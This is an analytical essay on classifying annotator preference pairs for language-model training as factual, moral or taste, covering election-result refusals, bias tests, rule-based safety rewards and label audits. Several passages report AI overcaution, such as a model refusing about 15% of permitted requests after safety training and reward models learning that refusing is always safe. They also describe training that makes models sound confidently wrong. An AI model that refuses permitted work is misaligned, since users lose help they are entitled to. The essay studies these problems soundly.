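The last case is the hardest to spot, because checking each sentence for accuracy would not reveal the slant. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes how selective evidence or one-sided framing can slant an answer "even when individual facts are correct". Some prompts in OpenAI's test use openly loaded wording. One refers to "racist border militarization", and another begins "Our country is being invaded".

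Suppose one answer reports a 20% rise in illegal border crossings and another calls the same rise an invasion. The coder can replace "invasion" with a neutral word and check whether this changes what readers think happened. If "invasion" had led them to think soldiers crossed the border, it was a false factual claim. If the replacement changes only their attitude to the crossings, "invasion" expressed a value judgment, and a preference for or against it is moral.

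Omissions need a different check: whether the missing fact would change the answer to the user's question. If a user asks whether a drug is safe and the answer leaves out a fatal side effect, the fault is factual. If a user asks whether a country should admit more immigrants, one answer may focus on wages and the other on the safety of refugees. How much space each topic deserves depends on how much it matters, which is a moral judgment.

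### Who decides whether a model names the winner

Some pairs about the 2020 election combine a settled fact with a question about how the system should behave: one answer says that Biden won, and the other declines to discuss the subject. This is Coyne's example of political controversy. He accepts that there is an objective fact about who won, but thinks that refusing to state it raises a question of democratic legitimacy, so a representative sample of the public should decide between the answers. He worries that a handful of designers would otherwise decide how a widely used system treats public controversies.

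Coyne's second reason is that political controversies seem to have no objective fact of the matter or, if there is one, that there is "reasonable disagreement" about it. This describes abortion well but fits the 2020 election badly, because we know from the certified count who won. The argument for putting the model's reply about the election to a vote therefore has to rest on legitimacy alone.

The case against such a vote is that it lets people who organise to deny a fact turn it into a moral question. Suppose a political movement denies an election result and persuades 30% of the public. The subject is now controversial, so the developer asks a representative sample whether the model should state the result. If everyone who believes the denial votes for refusal, they need only about 29% of everyone else to win. Some of those others may know who won but want the chatbot to stay out of an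 argument. The model then stops naming the winner, although nobody has produced evidence that the count was wrong. The same method would work against facts about vaccine safety, or about a massacre that a government denies.

Refusing to answer can also mislead. A model that names the winners of the 2012 and 2016 US presidential elections but declines to name the winner in 2020 suggests that the 2020 result is in doubt. The user can come away with a false belief even if every sentence the model writes is true.

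Coyne could reply that people in his scheme vote only on what a company's product should do, not on who won the election. Designers who decide alone can also give in to political pressure, and outsiders may never find out. He doesn't think annotators' authority has to be unlimited, so he could consistently rule out refusals on settled facts. He also warns elsewhere that developers who claim to defer to annotators while keeping most of the control can appear to share responsibility for harm that is still theirs. A company that wanted to avoid controversy could use a vote on the election answer as cover.

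The objection is strong enough that the public should vote only on general rules, if it votes at all. A developer could ask a sample of the public whether the model should state the result of any election once officials have certified it and the courts have dismissed the challenges. Voters would not know whose victory the rule would apply to next, and a campaign against one result would gain much less from the vote. A coder could then look up whether the refusal in the 2020 pair breaks the rule. The public might still have to decide how much an answer should say about the people who reject the result.

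### Why a majority verdict is weak evidence

Annotators can be wrong about an undisputed fact, but when a fact is disputed, it's more likely that many of them will make the same mistake. Some lack the knowledge to judge. Others share a false belief picked up from the same news sources, so their votes aren't independent. People's politics also affect which claims they call facts.

Annotators who don't know the answer may choose whichever response sounds more confident. Suppose 30% of annotators know the correct answer and the other 70% choose this way. Everyone votes for the more confident response when it is correct, and 70% still vote for it when it is wrong. When it is wrong, a panel of five has an 84% chance of reaching the wrong majority verdict, and a panel of 25 has a 98% chance. The larger panel does worse because each annotator is more likely to be wrong than right, which reverses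 the jury theorem's usual result.

The usual quality checks would not reveal that these annotators are relying on how confident an answer sounds, because they agree with one another fairly well and would give the same verdicts a week later. A reward model could also predict nearly every verdict of the larger panels from confidence alone, without learning which claims are true. Developers who train a language model on the reward model's scores would then reward it for sounding sure, which makes its errors harder for the next panel to catch.

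A "don't know" option helps if people use it. In a panel of 100 with the same proportions, the 30 who know the answer would be the majority of those voting only if more than 40 of the 70 who are guessing chose "don't know". Choosing annotators who know the subject is more reliable, as is having one person check the disputed claim against a good source.

The instructions given to annotators also affect how they judge facts. Chua and colleagues told their participants that there was "no single correct answer", which suits prompts about values but can lead to mistakes on factual ones. An annotator given that instruction might accept an incorrect date for Malaysian independence, such as 1965, out of politeness.

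A majority vote can still help a developer when the question is ambiguous. If 80 of 100 Malaysian annotators choose 1957 over 1963 as the year of independence, a Malaysian user who asks about independence without further detail probably means 1957, though the vote doesn't show that 1963 is wrong. When experts disagree or the event hasn't happened yet, the vote mostly measures popular opinion.

### What developers' rules count as contested

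OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model may adjust its tone and style to hints in the conversation, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. A user who writes casually can therefore get a casual answer, but the facts in it shouldn't change. To get a different factual stance, the user has to ask for it openly, for example by requesting a story in which Trump won in 2020. OpenAI also commits to never using its own hidden instructions in products such as ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose.

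The same post contrasts mathematics, which has objective criteria of success, with moral questions that have no one correct answer "upon which everyone can agree". This is close to the distinction between factual and moral comparisons, but contested facts fall somewhere between the two.

OpenAI's bias test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. A grading model penalises one-sided answers, but only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user hasn't asked for one side. It also penalises refusing to discuss politics when the Model Spec doesn't justify the refusal.

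Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out similar rules for the company's own platforms: factual accuracy on every topic, neutral terms in place of loaded ones where possible, and several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Customers who build on the model can set other standards within Anthropic's usage policy. Under either company's rules, a model should apparently answer a user who asks who won the 2020 election, without putting the question to a vote. OpenAI collects public feedback on the Model Spec, but its own staff approve the final changes.

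These rules leave the coder to decide what counts as a legitimate viewpoint or a consensus. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* promises objectivity on topics with "competing political, cultural, or ideological viewpoints" and says the goal is to help users explore several perspectives. Read literally, that would include who won the 2020 US presidential election, since politicians dispute that too. A critic of the bias test, in a post on the website of NEPC, an education policy centre in Colorado, objects that nobody needs both sides of flat-earth theory or Holocaust denial. The word "legitimate" partly answers the objection, because it lets a grader reject both views. But the grader, which was GPT-5 in OpenAI's test, then has to sort facts from opinions before it can measure bias.

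Anthropic's phrase also covers both questions that lack empirical consensus, such as the effect of the minimum wage on jobs, and questions that lack moral consensus, such as abortion. Giving users several perspectives is reasonable for both kinds. A coder should still label them separately, because a good study could one day settle how many jobs a minimum wage increase eliminates, and the developer would then need to find and correct the old verdicts.

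Anthropic's test for political bias suits moral questions better than factual ones. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for help from opposing political positions, and a grading model checks whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. That is a fair standard for two essays on abortion. But if one prompt asks for evidence that the 2020 election count was accurate and the other asks for evidence that fraud changed the winner, an honest model will have far more evidence to give for the first, and the test could score it as biased. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that, in some studies, models that focus on accuracy appeared biased when the facts favoured one side.

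The models that Anthropic tested in late 2025 scored between 66% and 97% for even-handedness, and its own two models scored 94% and 95%. These scores are evidence of equal treatment but don't show whether the answers were true. People find equal treatment hard to judge. Human graders agreed with one another 85% of the time in a similar exercise, while Anthropic's main grading model agreed with two other models 92% and 94% of the time. The grading models may apply the instructions more consistently than people do, or they may share a bias.

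### One disputed claim, step by step

A comment under *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that models separate empirical claims from value judgments instead of presenting "both sides". Coders can do the same with a disputed claim.

For example, two answers may disagree about whether young Malaysians have turned against Bumiputera privileges, which are preferences for Malays and other indigenous groups in areas such as education and business. The first answer says they have and that the privileges are unfair. It cites a 2024 survey in which 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. The second says young Malaysians support the privileges and are right to do so. It cites the same survey, in which 73% of Malay respondents wanted to keep them. Both figures are real, and Chua and colleagues report them from a national youth survey by the Merdeka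 Center, a Malaysian polling organisation.

The coder first rewrites the claim so that evidence could decide it. "Turned against" suggests a change over time, which would take at least two surveys to show. "Young Malaysians" could mean all of them or only those in one region or ethnic group, and the user asked about the whole country. A single survey can test the version "In 2024, more than half of young Malaysians preferred equal treatment to the privileges".

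Checking the evidence shows that both answers overstate what the survey found. In the national sample, 48% favoured equal treatment and 49% favoured the privileges. The survey therefore doesn't show a majority for either side, or even which side was ahead, because even a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about six percentage points on a lead that small. Each answer cites a true figure about one part of the country but omits the national figure, which changes the answer to the user's question.

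The coder then labels what remains. The claim about public opinion is factual, and neither answer is better on it. The question of whether the privileges are fair is moral, since no survey of young people could settle it and each side wants the law to follow its view. The pair is therefore mixed. If 70 of 100 annotators preferred the first answer, their vote may show how they feel about the privileges, but the developer shouldn't use it to teach a model what young Malaysians think.

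## Safety refusals

When one model answers a risky request and another refuses it, the pair is usually mixed as well. An annotator who prefers the refusal may expect the answer to get someone hurt, may know that the company's policy forbids it, or may think that even a small risk is too much. If both models refuse, the annotator may find one apology less irritating. A coder can separate these reasons by asking four questions about the pair.

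| Question | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the answer to cause harm? | Factual, often a forecast | Evidence about who asks and what the answer adds to what they could already find |
| Does a written policy forbid it? | Factual, relative to that policy | The text of the policy |
| How much risk is acceptable for how much benefit? | Moral | No agreed procedure |
| How should a refusal be worded? | Mostly taste | Usually nothing |

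### A video game about overthrowing the government

In one MultiPref pair that Zhang and colleagues print, a user asks what concepts to include in a video game whose objective is to overthrow the US government. One answer is an apology and a refusal. The other opens with praise for the question, then covers the politics, sociology and psychology the game would need.

Giving a designer rival factions, a way to win public support and a government that fights back is very unlikely to cause harm, because a real plotter could find all of that in any history of a revolution. An annotator who expects the answer to help someone stage a coup is probably mistaken. The likelihood of harm is much harder to estimate for other requests. Nobody knows how many of the people who ask about a poison mean to use it, so a coder should treat that likelihood as a forecast and judge it by the evidence so far.

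Whether a policy forbids the answer depends on which policy applies. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) give an example policy they wrote for experiments at OpenAI. Under this policy, a model refuses requests for advice on wrongdoing but helps with news reports and historical summaries about crime. Designing a game isn't wrongdoing, so the model should answer. The coder still has to interpret the policy a little, because it lists fiction among the permitted requests about self-harm but doesn't mention it under criminal advice.

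Suppose an answer has a probability p of causing harm of size H, and brings an average benefit of B across everyone who asks. If only these consequences count, answering is worth the risk when p × H is less than B.

Three annotators might disagree about whether a model should say which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, since the answer could protect a family or help a poisoner. Each multiplies the chance of harm, p, by its severity, H, and compares the result with the benefit, B, which is set at 1. Dina puts p at 1 in 10,000 and H at 1,000, so her p × H is 0.1 and she wants the model to answer. Omar accepts her estimate of p but puts H at 100,000, which gives 10, so he wants a refusal. Ruth agrees with Dina about H but puts p at 1 in 100, which also gives 10, so she wants a refusal too.

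Omar and Ruth both prefer the refusal, but for different reasons. Good evidence that harm is rare would change Ruth's vote but not Omar's, because he already believes it is rare. His disagreement with Dina is moral. A dataset that records only "prefers the refusal" can't distinguish his vote from Ruth's.

For the video game, p is so small that answering is the better choice under almost any weights. Someone could still object that nobody should make entertainment out of overthrowing an elected government. That objection is also moral, and it doesn't depend on how large the risk is.

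Wording matters only if the model is going to refuse, and the choice is then mostly a matter of taste. The model could give a bare apology, explain the rule or offer to set the game in an imaginary country. But a refusal can also contain facts. Mu and colleagues found that some annotators who ranked replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country.

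### Applying a rule or giving one's own view

An annotator who sees the video-game pair could report what the company's policy requires or what they personally think the model should do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies one belief that the developer has written into the guidelines. They call the second descriptive annotation, which developers use to learn what different people believe.

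Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on hate speech. They randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two annotators.

| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
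| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria and only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators given the short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their own views, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts divided their members. The annotators apparently filled gaps in the definition with their own opinions. The same thing could easily happen if a developer asked which of two answers is "safer" and defined the word in one sentence. The developer would believe that 20 annotators were applying the same rule when each was applying their own.

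A κ of 0.78 shows that people can apply detailed guidelines consistently. A group with worse guidelines could agree just as well, so high agreement doesn't show that the guidelines define hate speech correctly.

Röttger and colleagues treat a split vote among annotators applying a rule as a sign that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. If annotators are giving their own views instead, the split may be what the developer wanted to measure, and measuring it well takes many people. They mention a study of toxic language that had 641 annotators judge only 15 examples.

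A developer can ask two questions about a refusal, as long as it records the answers in separate columns. The first is "Does our policy allow this response?", which has a correct answer that trained annotators can look up. The second is "Should a model be allowed to give this response?", which is a survey question, and some respondents will disagree with the policy.

### Correct under a policy

Mu and colleagues show how a developer can build a policy into training. Their policy sorts requests into categories and assigns one of three responses to each. A hard refusal is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for someone who writes about wanting to die, acknowledges their feelings but withholds any method of suicide. The model should comply with all other requests, including harmless ones on sensitive subjects.

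They then broke the policy down into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it contains an apology or criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. A rule-based reward turns these estimates into bonuses and penalties and adds them to the ordinary reward-model score:

total reward = reward-model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is an estimated probability or a combination of several, and each has a weight w. The reward model was trained only on helpfulness comparisons, so it may well give a high score to an answer that the policy forbids.

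For example, suppose a user asks for malware, and the reward model gives 3 to working code, 1.5 to a refusal that scolds the user and 1 to a plain refusal. Suppose also that forbidden content carries a penalty of 3, a clear statement that the model can't help earns a bonus of 1 and criticism carries a penalty of 1. If the estimates are certain, the totals become 0 for the code, 1.5 for the scolding refusal and 2 for the plain one, which matches the order set by the policy. Mu and colleagues fit the weights so that each better answer leads by at least 1, which in this example would mean raising the penalty for criticism to 1.5.

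One study compared three ways of training a large model. Researchers who knew the policy well then checked the answers without knowing which model produced each one.

| Training | Answers free of forbidden content | Permitted requests that the model didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety comparisons added | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

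The annotators behind the middle row had worked under similar instructions for months, yet the model they helped train refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered. An earlier version refused all of them. Mu and colleagues traced that failure to the choice of comparisons, so a coder who checked each verdict against the policy could have found no errors. Only a third of the permitted requests had come with a refusal that annotators ranked low, so the reward model's training data contained plenty of good refusals and too few bad ones. Safety comparisons made up only about 1% of that data, but that was enough to cause the failure.

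Applying a policy also takes some judgment. Mu and colleagues had both people and software label each request with the type of response it should get. The labels matched on 85% of the requests that the software marked to be answered, 90% of those it marked for a hard refusal and 96% of those for a soft refusal.

OpenAI's more recent practice still relies on written rules. Under the October 2025 version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), models should obey instructions unless those instructions fall into specific categories that require a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as is safe. OpenAI's March 2026 post about the document describes a small set of hard rules that users can't override, mostly covering catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law.

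An example in the same post shows how far a policy can be from an estimate of harm. A user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. Smoking kills millions of people a year, so a successful tobacco company would probably do far more harm than a video game about a coup. But under the Model Spec, the compliant answer provides the plan and an answer that dwells on the ethics of selling tobacco breaks the rules, so an annotator who prefers the second answer has chosen wrongly.

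That annotator may still be right that models shouldn't help to found tobacco companies, just as a driver can accept a photograph proving that they broke the speed limit and still argue that the limit is too low. Mu and colleagues separate the question of whether a response follows a policy from the question of whether the policy is right. They assume that the relevant people have already agreed on a policy, and they call the design of policies "out of scope".

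A coder should therefore label such a comparison factual and record the policy's name and date. The date matters because a policy revision can reverse the correct answer even if nothing else in the world has changed. Mu and colleagues tested a reward model trained on outdated safety data, and the model trained with it refused too many requests that the new policy permitted.

### How often people disagree, and who

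Disagreement over whether to refuse was fairly rare in the pairs that Zhang and colleagues read. In MultiPref, one answer complied and the other refused in 5% of the diverging pairs, and both refused in 20%. Since about 39% of all MultiPref pairs diverged, people were divided over whether to refuse in roughly 2% of the whole dataset and over how to refuse in roughly 8%. These estimates are rough because the sample was small, and the 5% figure comes from only five pairs out of 100.

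The proportions also depend on the prompts. A dataset full of openly harmful requests will contain many pairs in which both responses are refusals, because most models decline such requests.

Two refusals can differ in substance as well as wording. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asks why Latinos are privileged. One reply is that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression. The other is an apology and a flat statement that they aren't privileged. Because the replies make different claims about society, it would be wrong to classify this pair as a matter of taste just because both are refusals.

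Language models used as judges are biased in how they rate refusals. When annotators disagreed over whether complying or refusing was better, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, and called the rest ties. Between two refusals, it preferred the one that criticised the user's request or values 65% of the time, and rejected the one that clearly stated an inability to help 71% of the time.

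Mu and colleagues' policy for hard refusals ranks these features the other way round, with a plain statement of inability at the top and a deduction for criticism. A developer who left such comparisons to a judge without giving it the policy could end up training the model to break it. (The critical refusals may have won for some other reason, such as being longer or more specific.)

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) studied who disagrees about harm by having 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top. Participants used their own values to place prompts in between, so this was descriptive annotation. To get mostly borderline prompts, Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 requests,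 from harmless to plainly harmful, and picked the 150 mainly from the middle of that range.

Features of the prompts accounted for 27% of the variation in ratings, while annotators' personal traits accounted for only 2.3%, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits. They point out that traits could never explain much of the total variation, because most of it lies between prompts. People gave higher ratings to prompts that involved harm to children, self-harm or crime, and lower ratings to prompts that involved psychological or social harm.

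People who had experienced more abuse online, or who used social media more, tended to rate prompts as more harmful. Men, liberals and people with more education tended to rate them as less harmful. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation didn't predict ratings on their own. Political differences were larger when combined with experience of online abuse, so the effect of one trait can depend on another.

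Knowing a person's earlier ratings improved predictions more than these small effects might suggest. GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings of 50 new prompts with an average error of about 20 points when it had seen that person's ratings of the other 100, and about 25 points when it had seen only the group's averages. People therefore have individual leanings about harm that the group average doesn't show. Some of the remaining error may be noise, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of these prompts.

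A rating of harmfulness combines how likely harm is with how much it matters, so the disagreement that Li and colleagues interpret as a difference in perspectives and values could be partly factual. Someone who has suffered abuse online may give a higher rating because they know better what such requests lead to, which is a factual difference. They may also care more about victims, which is a moral difference. A developer could separate the two by asking how many of 1,000 people who send a given request would go on to hurt someone, and then how many harmless users it would be right to turn away to stop one person who would.

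The ratings are also of requests, whereas preference comparisons are between answers. A person can find a question about self-harm alarming and still think a particular answer to it is safe.

### Separate verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness

Some datasets collect judgments of helpfulness and harm separately. For Anthropic's 2022 data, some crowdworkers compared answers for helpfulness, while others tried to provoke harmful ones and compared the replies for harm. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, includes both comparisons for the same pair of answers and labels each answer as safe or unsafe.

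Some pairs are easy to sort when they have verdicts on both helpfulness and harmlessness. If one answer is both more helpful and less harmful, it wins however the two qualities are weighted. If one answer is more helpful but also more harmful, choosing between them requires deciding how much harm is acceptable for how much help, so the coder knows that the pair involves a moral judgment. Individual pairs in Anthropic's data can't be sorted this way because the two verdicts come from different conversations.

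An annotator who has to pick the less harmful answer in the video-game pair may well choose the refusal, because it can hardly hurt anyone, even though the other answer is harmless too. A reward model trained on many such verdicts can learn that refusing is always the safe option. PKU-SafeRLHF helps avoid this problem by having annotators mark each answer's safety separately, so they can mark both as safe.

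An annotator may call an answer harmful because it could injure someone, breaks a rule or is rude, and neither dataset separates these reasons. Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide what "harmless" meant, but Coyne notes that its researchers also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which mixed their judgments with the crowdworkers'.

A developer could keep the two verdicts and ask raters to give a reason for their verdict on harm, with options such as "could hurt someone", "against the policy" and "offensive". This would separate predictions of harm, which experts can check, from complaints about tone.

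### Who should decide what a model refuses

Coyne gives two reasons for leaving a judgment to developers. First, he thinks they have a property right in how their product talks, which matters most for style and helpfulness. Second, it may be desirable for someone to remain accountable for harm. If a company binds itself to annotators' verdicts and an answer then helps a poisoner, the company can partly excuse itself, and the annotators can hardly be held accountable in its place. Developers also know things the public doesn't, such as how people have tried to misuse earlier models.

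The argument for letting the public decide what models refuse is that the public bears the harm from mistakes. A poisoner's victim may never have used the model, and an unnecessary refusal can hinder a nurse who asks about overdoses or a novelist who asks about poisons. Coyne warns that letting a few designers make such choices risks elitism and paternalism. Companies also face conflicting incentives. One answer that helps a criminal can become a scandal, while thousands of needless refusals seldom make the news, so a company that guards its reputation will tend to refuse too much. Competition for users pushes companies to refuse less. These pressures may not balance at a level of risk the public would accept.

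Neither position is convincing for all four questions. Experts should estimate how many people would misuse an answer, using evidence that outsiders can check. A vote is a bad way to make that estimate, and a company's unexplained hunch isn't much better. The developer and trained annotators should apply the policy and choose most of the wording, since hardly anyone else has a claim to a say in how a company phrases its refusals.

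The public has its strongest claim to decide when the question is how much risk to accept, because people who disagree about this are asking one another to bear the danger or go without the help. The developer can remain responsible even if it accepts the public's decision, just as a car company is responsible for faulty brakes even though it doesn't set the speed limit.

A public decision could also harm a minority. Most people will never need advice on using illegal drugs more safely, and they might vote to forbid it without thinking of those who do. The people most affected by a rule should therefore be heard before the vote. Voters should also see the experts' estimate of the risk, because otherwise Ruth's mistake about the chance of harm will count as a moral conviction.

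Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules in OpenAI's pilot studies, which led to some changes in the Model Spec. The participants weren't yet representative of the wider public. OpenAI argues that written rules at least give people something to debate, whereas an instruction to "be helpful and safe" would leave the boundaries of refusal to the model. That is a real advantage, but OpenAI still makes the final decision.

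A binding vote would also require deciding who votes. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which people everywhere regarded support for mass murder as very harmful but disagreed widely about sexually explicit language. One set of rules on support for mass murder could serve all eight countries, but a single worldwide vote on sexually explicit language would mostly impose the larger countries' standards on the smaller ones.

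## Checking the sorting and deciding who does it

Leaving estimates of harm to experts and choices about risk to the public works only if coders have told the two apart. If a coder files a moral question as factual, the public never sees it, and nothing in the dataset shows that anyone made a choice. A developer therefore needs to check a finished sort, including labels that nobody has questioned.

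### A sorter that is right nine times in ten

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons: 600 about taste, 300 factual and 100 moral. The example leaves out community standards to keep the sums short. A sorter, either a person or a program, labels 90% of each kind correctly and splits its errors evenly between the other two kinds.

| True kind | Labelled taste | Labelled factual | Labelled moral | Total |
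|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 540 | 30 | 30 | 600 |
| Factual | 15 | 270 | 15 | 300 |
| Moral | 5 | 5 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 560 | 305 | 135 | 1,000 |
| Share of labels that are wrong | 3.6% | 11.5% | 33.3% | 10% |

The sorter labels 135 comparisons moral, but only 90 of them are, so a third of the moral labels are wrong. This happens because moral comparisons are rare, not because the sorter is worse at them than at the others. It labels only 5% of the 900 other comparisons moral, but that adds 45 wrong labels to the 90 correct ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and it affects any rare kind.

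A public panel that received this group would spend a third of its time on questions of taste and fact, such as poems and dosages. A second coder can remove most of these in about four and a half hours, at two minutes a pair. If she is also 90% accurate and her mistakes are independent of the sorter's, she will confirm 81 of the 90 moral comparisons and only about two of the 45 others. She will also reject nine real moral comparisons, so a third coder should read the pairs on which she and the sorter disagree. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because two coders who follow the same faulty rule will make the same mistakes.

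The ten moral comparisons that the sorter mislabeled are harder to find. Five are among the 560 comparisons labeled as taste, and a random check of 50 of those 560 has only a 37% chance of including any of the five.

### Drawing a sample that can find the errors

A random sample of the dataset is a poor test of how well a sorter handles the rarest kind of comparison. In the example, a sorter that never used the moral label but got everything else right would still be 90% accurate. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes the same problem in labelling harmful text. Harmful examples are rare, so random audits seldom include them, and the many harmless ones make accuracy look high.

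It is better to recheck a fixed number of labels from each kind, say 50, and weight each kind's error rate by its share of the dataset. Pooling the 150 labels without weighting would give an error rate of about 16%, when the true rate is 10%.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) provides a good model for such a check in its review of labels for tasks in a cybersecurity test. Two rounds of labelling by language models had agreed on 1,400 tasks. The researchers sampled 90 of these, drawing more heavily from the categories that indicated a fault, and gave each one to one or more of two reviewers who couldn't see the earlier labels. The review changed two labels, which is 2.2% of the sample but 0.85% after weighting, or about 12 errors in the 1,400. The researchers don't treat 0.85% as an upper limit, because groups with no observed errors may still contain some. For example, a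 group with an error rate of almost 6% could still produce 50 correct labels out of 50.

A sample can also miss a pattern in the errors. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report on a check of all 400,000 labels in a standard collection of scanned documents, which took seven student volunteers about two years. Overall, 10.5% of the labels were wrong, but the rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Of the relabelled letters, 84% were really memos. An earlier estimate of the error rate, based on a sample, was almost a percentage point too low, perhaps because people notice some recurring mistakes only after reading many similar documents.

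Software that searches for label errors can miss such patterns too. It usually trains a model on the labels and flags those that contradict the model's predictions. If coders repeatedly make the same mistake, such as calling moral questions factual whenever the answers cite statistics, the model can learn the mistake, and the software then won't flag it. After the blind check, someone should read a long run of pairs with the same label and look for repeated mistakes.

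Random checks are expensive, so a developer may prefer to check only the labels that a model is unsure about. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) develops methods for doing this that control the error rate even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. But these methods count any disagreement with a person's reference label as an error. If the people who wrote those labels misunderstood what makes a question moral, the methods will reproduce their misunderstanding, so developers still need random checks.

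The auditor should also decide in advance when to stop. An auditor who stops as soon as the results look good will tend to report too few errors. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) avoids this bias with confidence sequences, which are error ranges that remain valid no matter when the auditor stops.

### Changing the coder and the prompt

People tend to call their own side's claims factual, but two groups of coders can do this and still label the same number of claims factual. Suppose 50 claims favor the left and 50 favor the right. Left-leaning coders label 40 of the left's claims and 30 of the right's factual, while right-leaning coders label 30 of the left's and 40 of the right's factual. Each group labels 70 claims factual, but they disagree about at least 20. The auditor should therefore compare the groups claim by claim.

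It also helps to know what coders think about moral questions before they start. In *The dual nature of partisan prejudice*, supporters of different parties said how far they agreed with each of 16 divisive moral statements, including one about abortion, and whether two people who disagreed about a statement could both be right. A developer can ask coders the same questions. If the coders with the strongest opinions on abortion are the ones who label abortion comparisons factual, they may be confusing certainty with evidence.

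A similar check could show whether coders' general views about morality affect their labels. Coders could do a task from *Anti-Realist Pluralism* in which people choose whether morality is most like science, religion, social convention, personal taste, superstition or exclamations. If the codebook works, their answers shouldn't predict their labels, because the labels should depend only on whether people have an agreed way to settle the question.

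When coders come from different cultures, the auditor should compare the labels they assign and ignore which option they pick. A Korean coder and an American coder may disagree about which of two greetings is more polite, and each may be right about their own community, but both should label the comparison a community standard.

Such a comparison can reveal questions that a sort has left out. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes a filter that accepts only controversial topics with a clear left-right divide in US or Western politics. It explicitly excludes regional conflicts that don't fit that divide. Coders in Malaysia would probably object if a similar filter dropped the dispute over Bumiputera privileges from a dataset meant for them.

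A developer that can't hire coders in every country can use a language model to help choose which pairs to show the coders it has. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) uses a prompt that tells a model to act as an expert from a given country and classify an issue before judging an answer's values. But the answers given in different national roles all come from the same model, so they can't replace coders from those countries.

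The auditor can then edit the prompts and responses to test the labels. Changing the tone or swapping one political party for another shouldn't change a label. If a coder calls a question about fraud in the 2020 US election moral and the same question about 2016 factual, at least one label is wrong. Other edits should change the label. If two essays on abortion argue opposite sides and one contains an invented statistic, the pair is mixed. Once the auditor replaces that statistic with a real one, only the moral difference is left. A coder who still calls the pair mixed is probably reacting to the presence of a number.

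Rewriting a comparison may change annotators' verdicts even if its label is right. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports that people can reverse their ranking of which treatments are more ethical when the question changes form, for example from a matching task to a choice. The comparison is moral in both forms, so the auditor should keep the moral label and record that the verdicts are unstable.

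### What each mistake costs

Before arguing about a doubtful label, a developer can rerun the merging step under the other label and see whether the result changes. Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer an answer that gives the daily limit for paracetamol as 8 grams, and three prefer one that gives the correct limit of 4 grams. Under the factual label, the developer checks a reference and the 4-gram answer wins outright. Under the taste label, the 8-gram answer gets a 70% share. If all ten annotators had chosen the 4-gram answer, both labels would have given the same result, and the coder could have settled the label later.

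*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* likewise recommends that auditors consider both where errors are likely and how correcting them would affect the final result. In its data on wildlife in Kenya, the diversity score fell from 8.16 to 4.94 after experts corrected the species labels. Conservation payments depend on such scores, so the errors had a direct financial cost.

**Treating a fact as taste** keeps a false answer as one option among others. Defining reasonable answers by popularity encourages this mistake. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". They describe one type of model that presents every reasonable answer. Read literally, this would put the denial of an election result next to the result once enough people believed the denial.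 However, they allow extra restrictions and warn that a badly drawn range of answers creates false balance. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, add that repetition can make a false claim feel truer, so a model that echoes a user's mistake may strengthen the user's belief in it.

Treating a taste comparison as factual discards legitimate minority preferences. If 70% of annotators prefer one poem, the developer records it as the correct answer and trains the model as if the other 30% had made a mistake. If the developer also removes annotators who seem inaccurate, people with unusual tastes will be among them, and later votes will look more unanimous than they should.

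Labeling a moral question as factual or as a matter of taste hides a decision by the developer. If the developer labels assisted dying factual, the majority's view or an expert's counts as the correct answer. If the developer labels it taste, the model can give each user the view they already hold. That amounts to deciding that assisted dying is a private matter, which its opponents reject.

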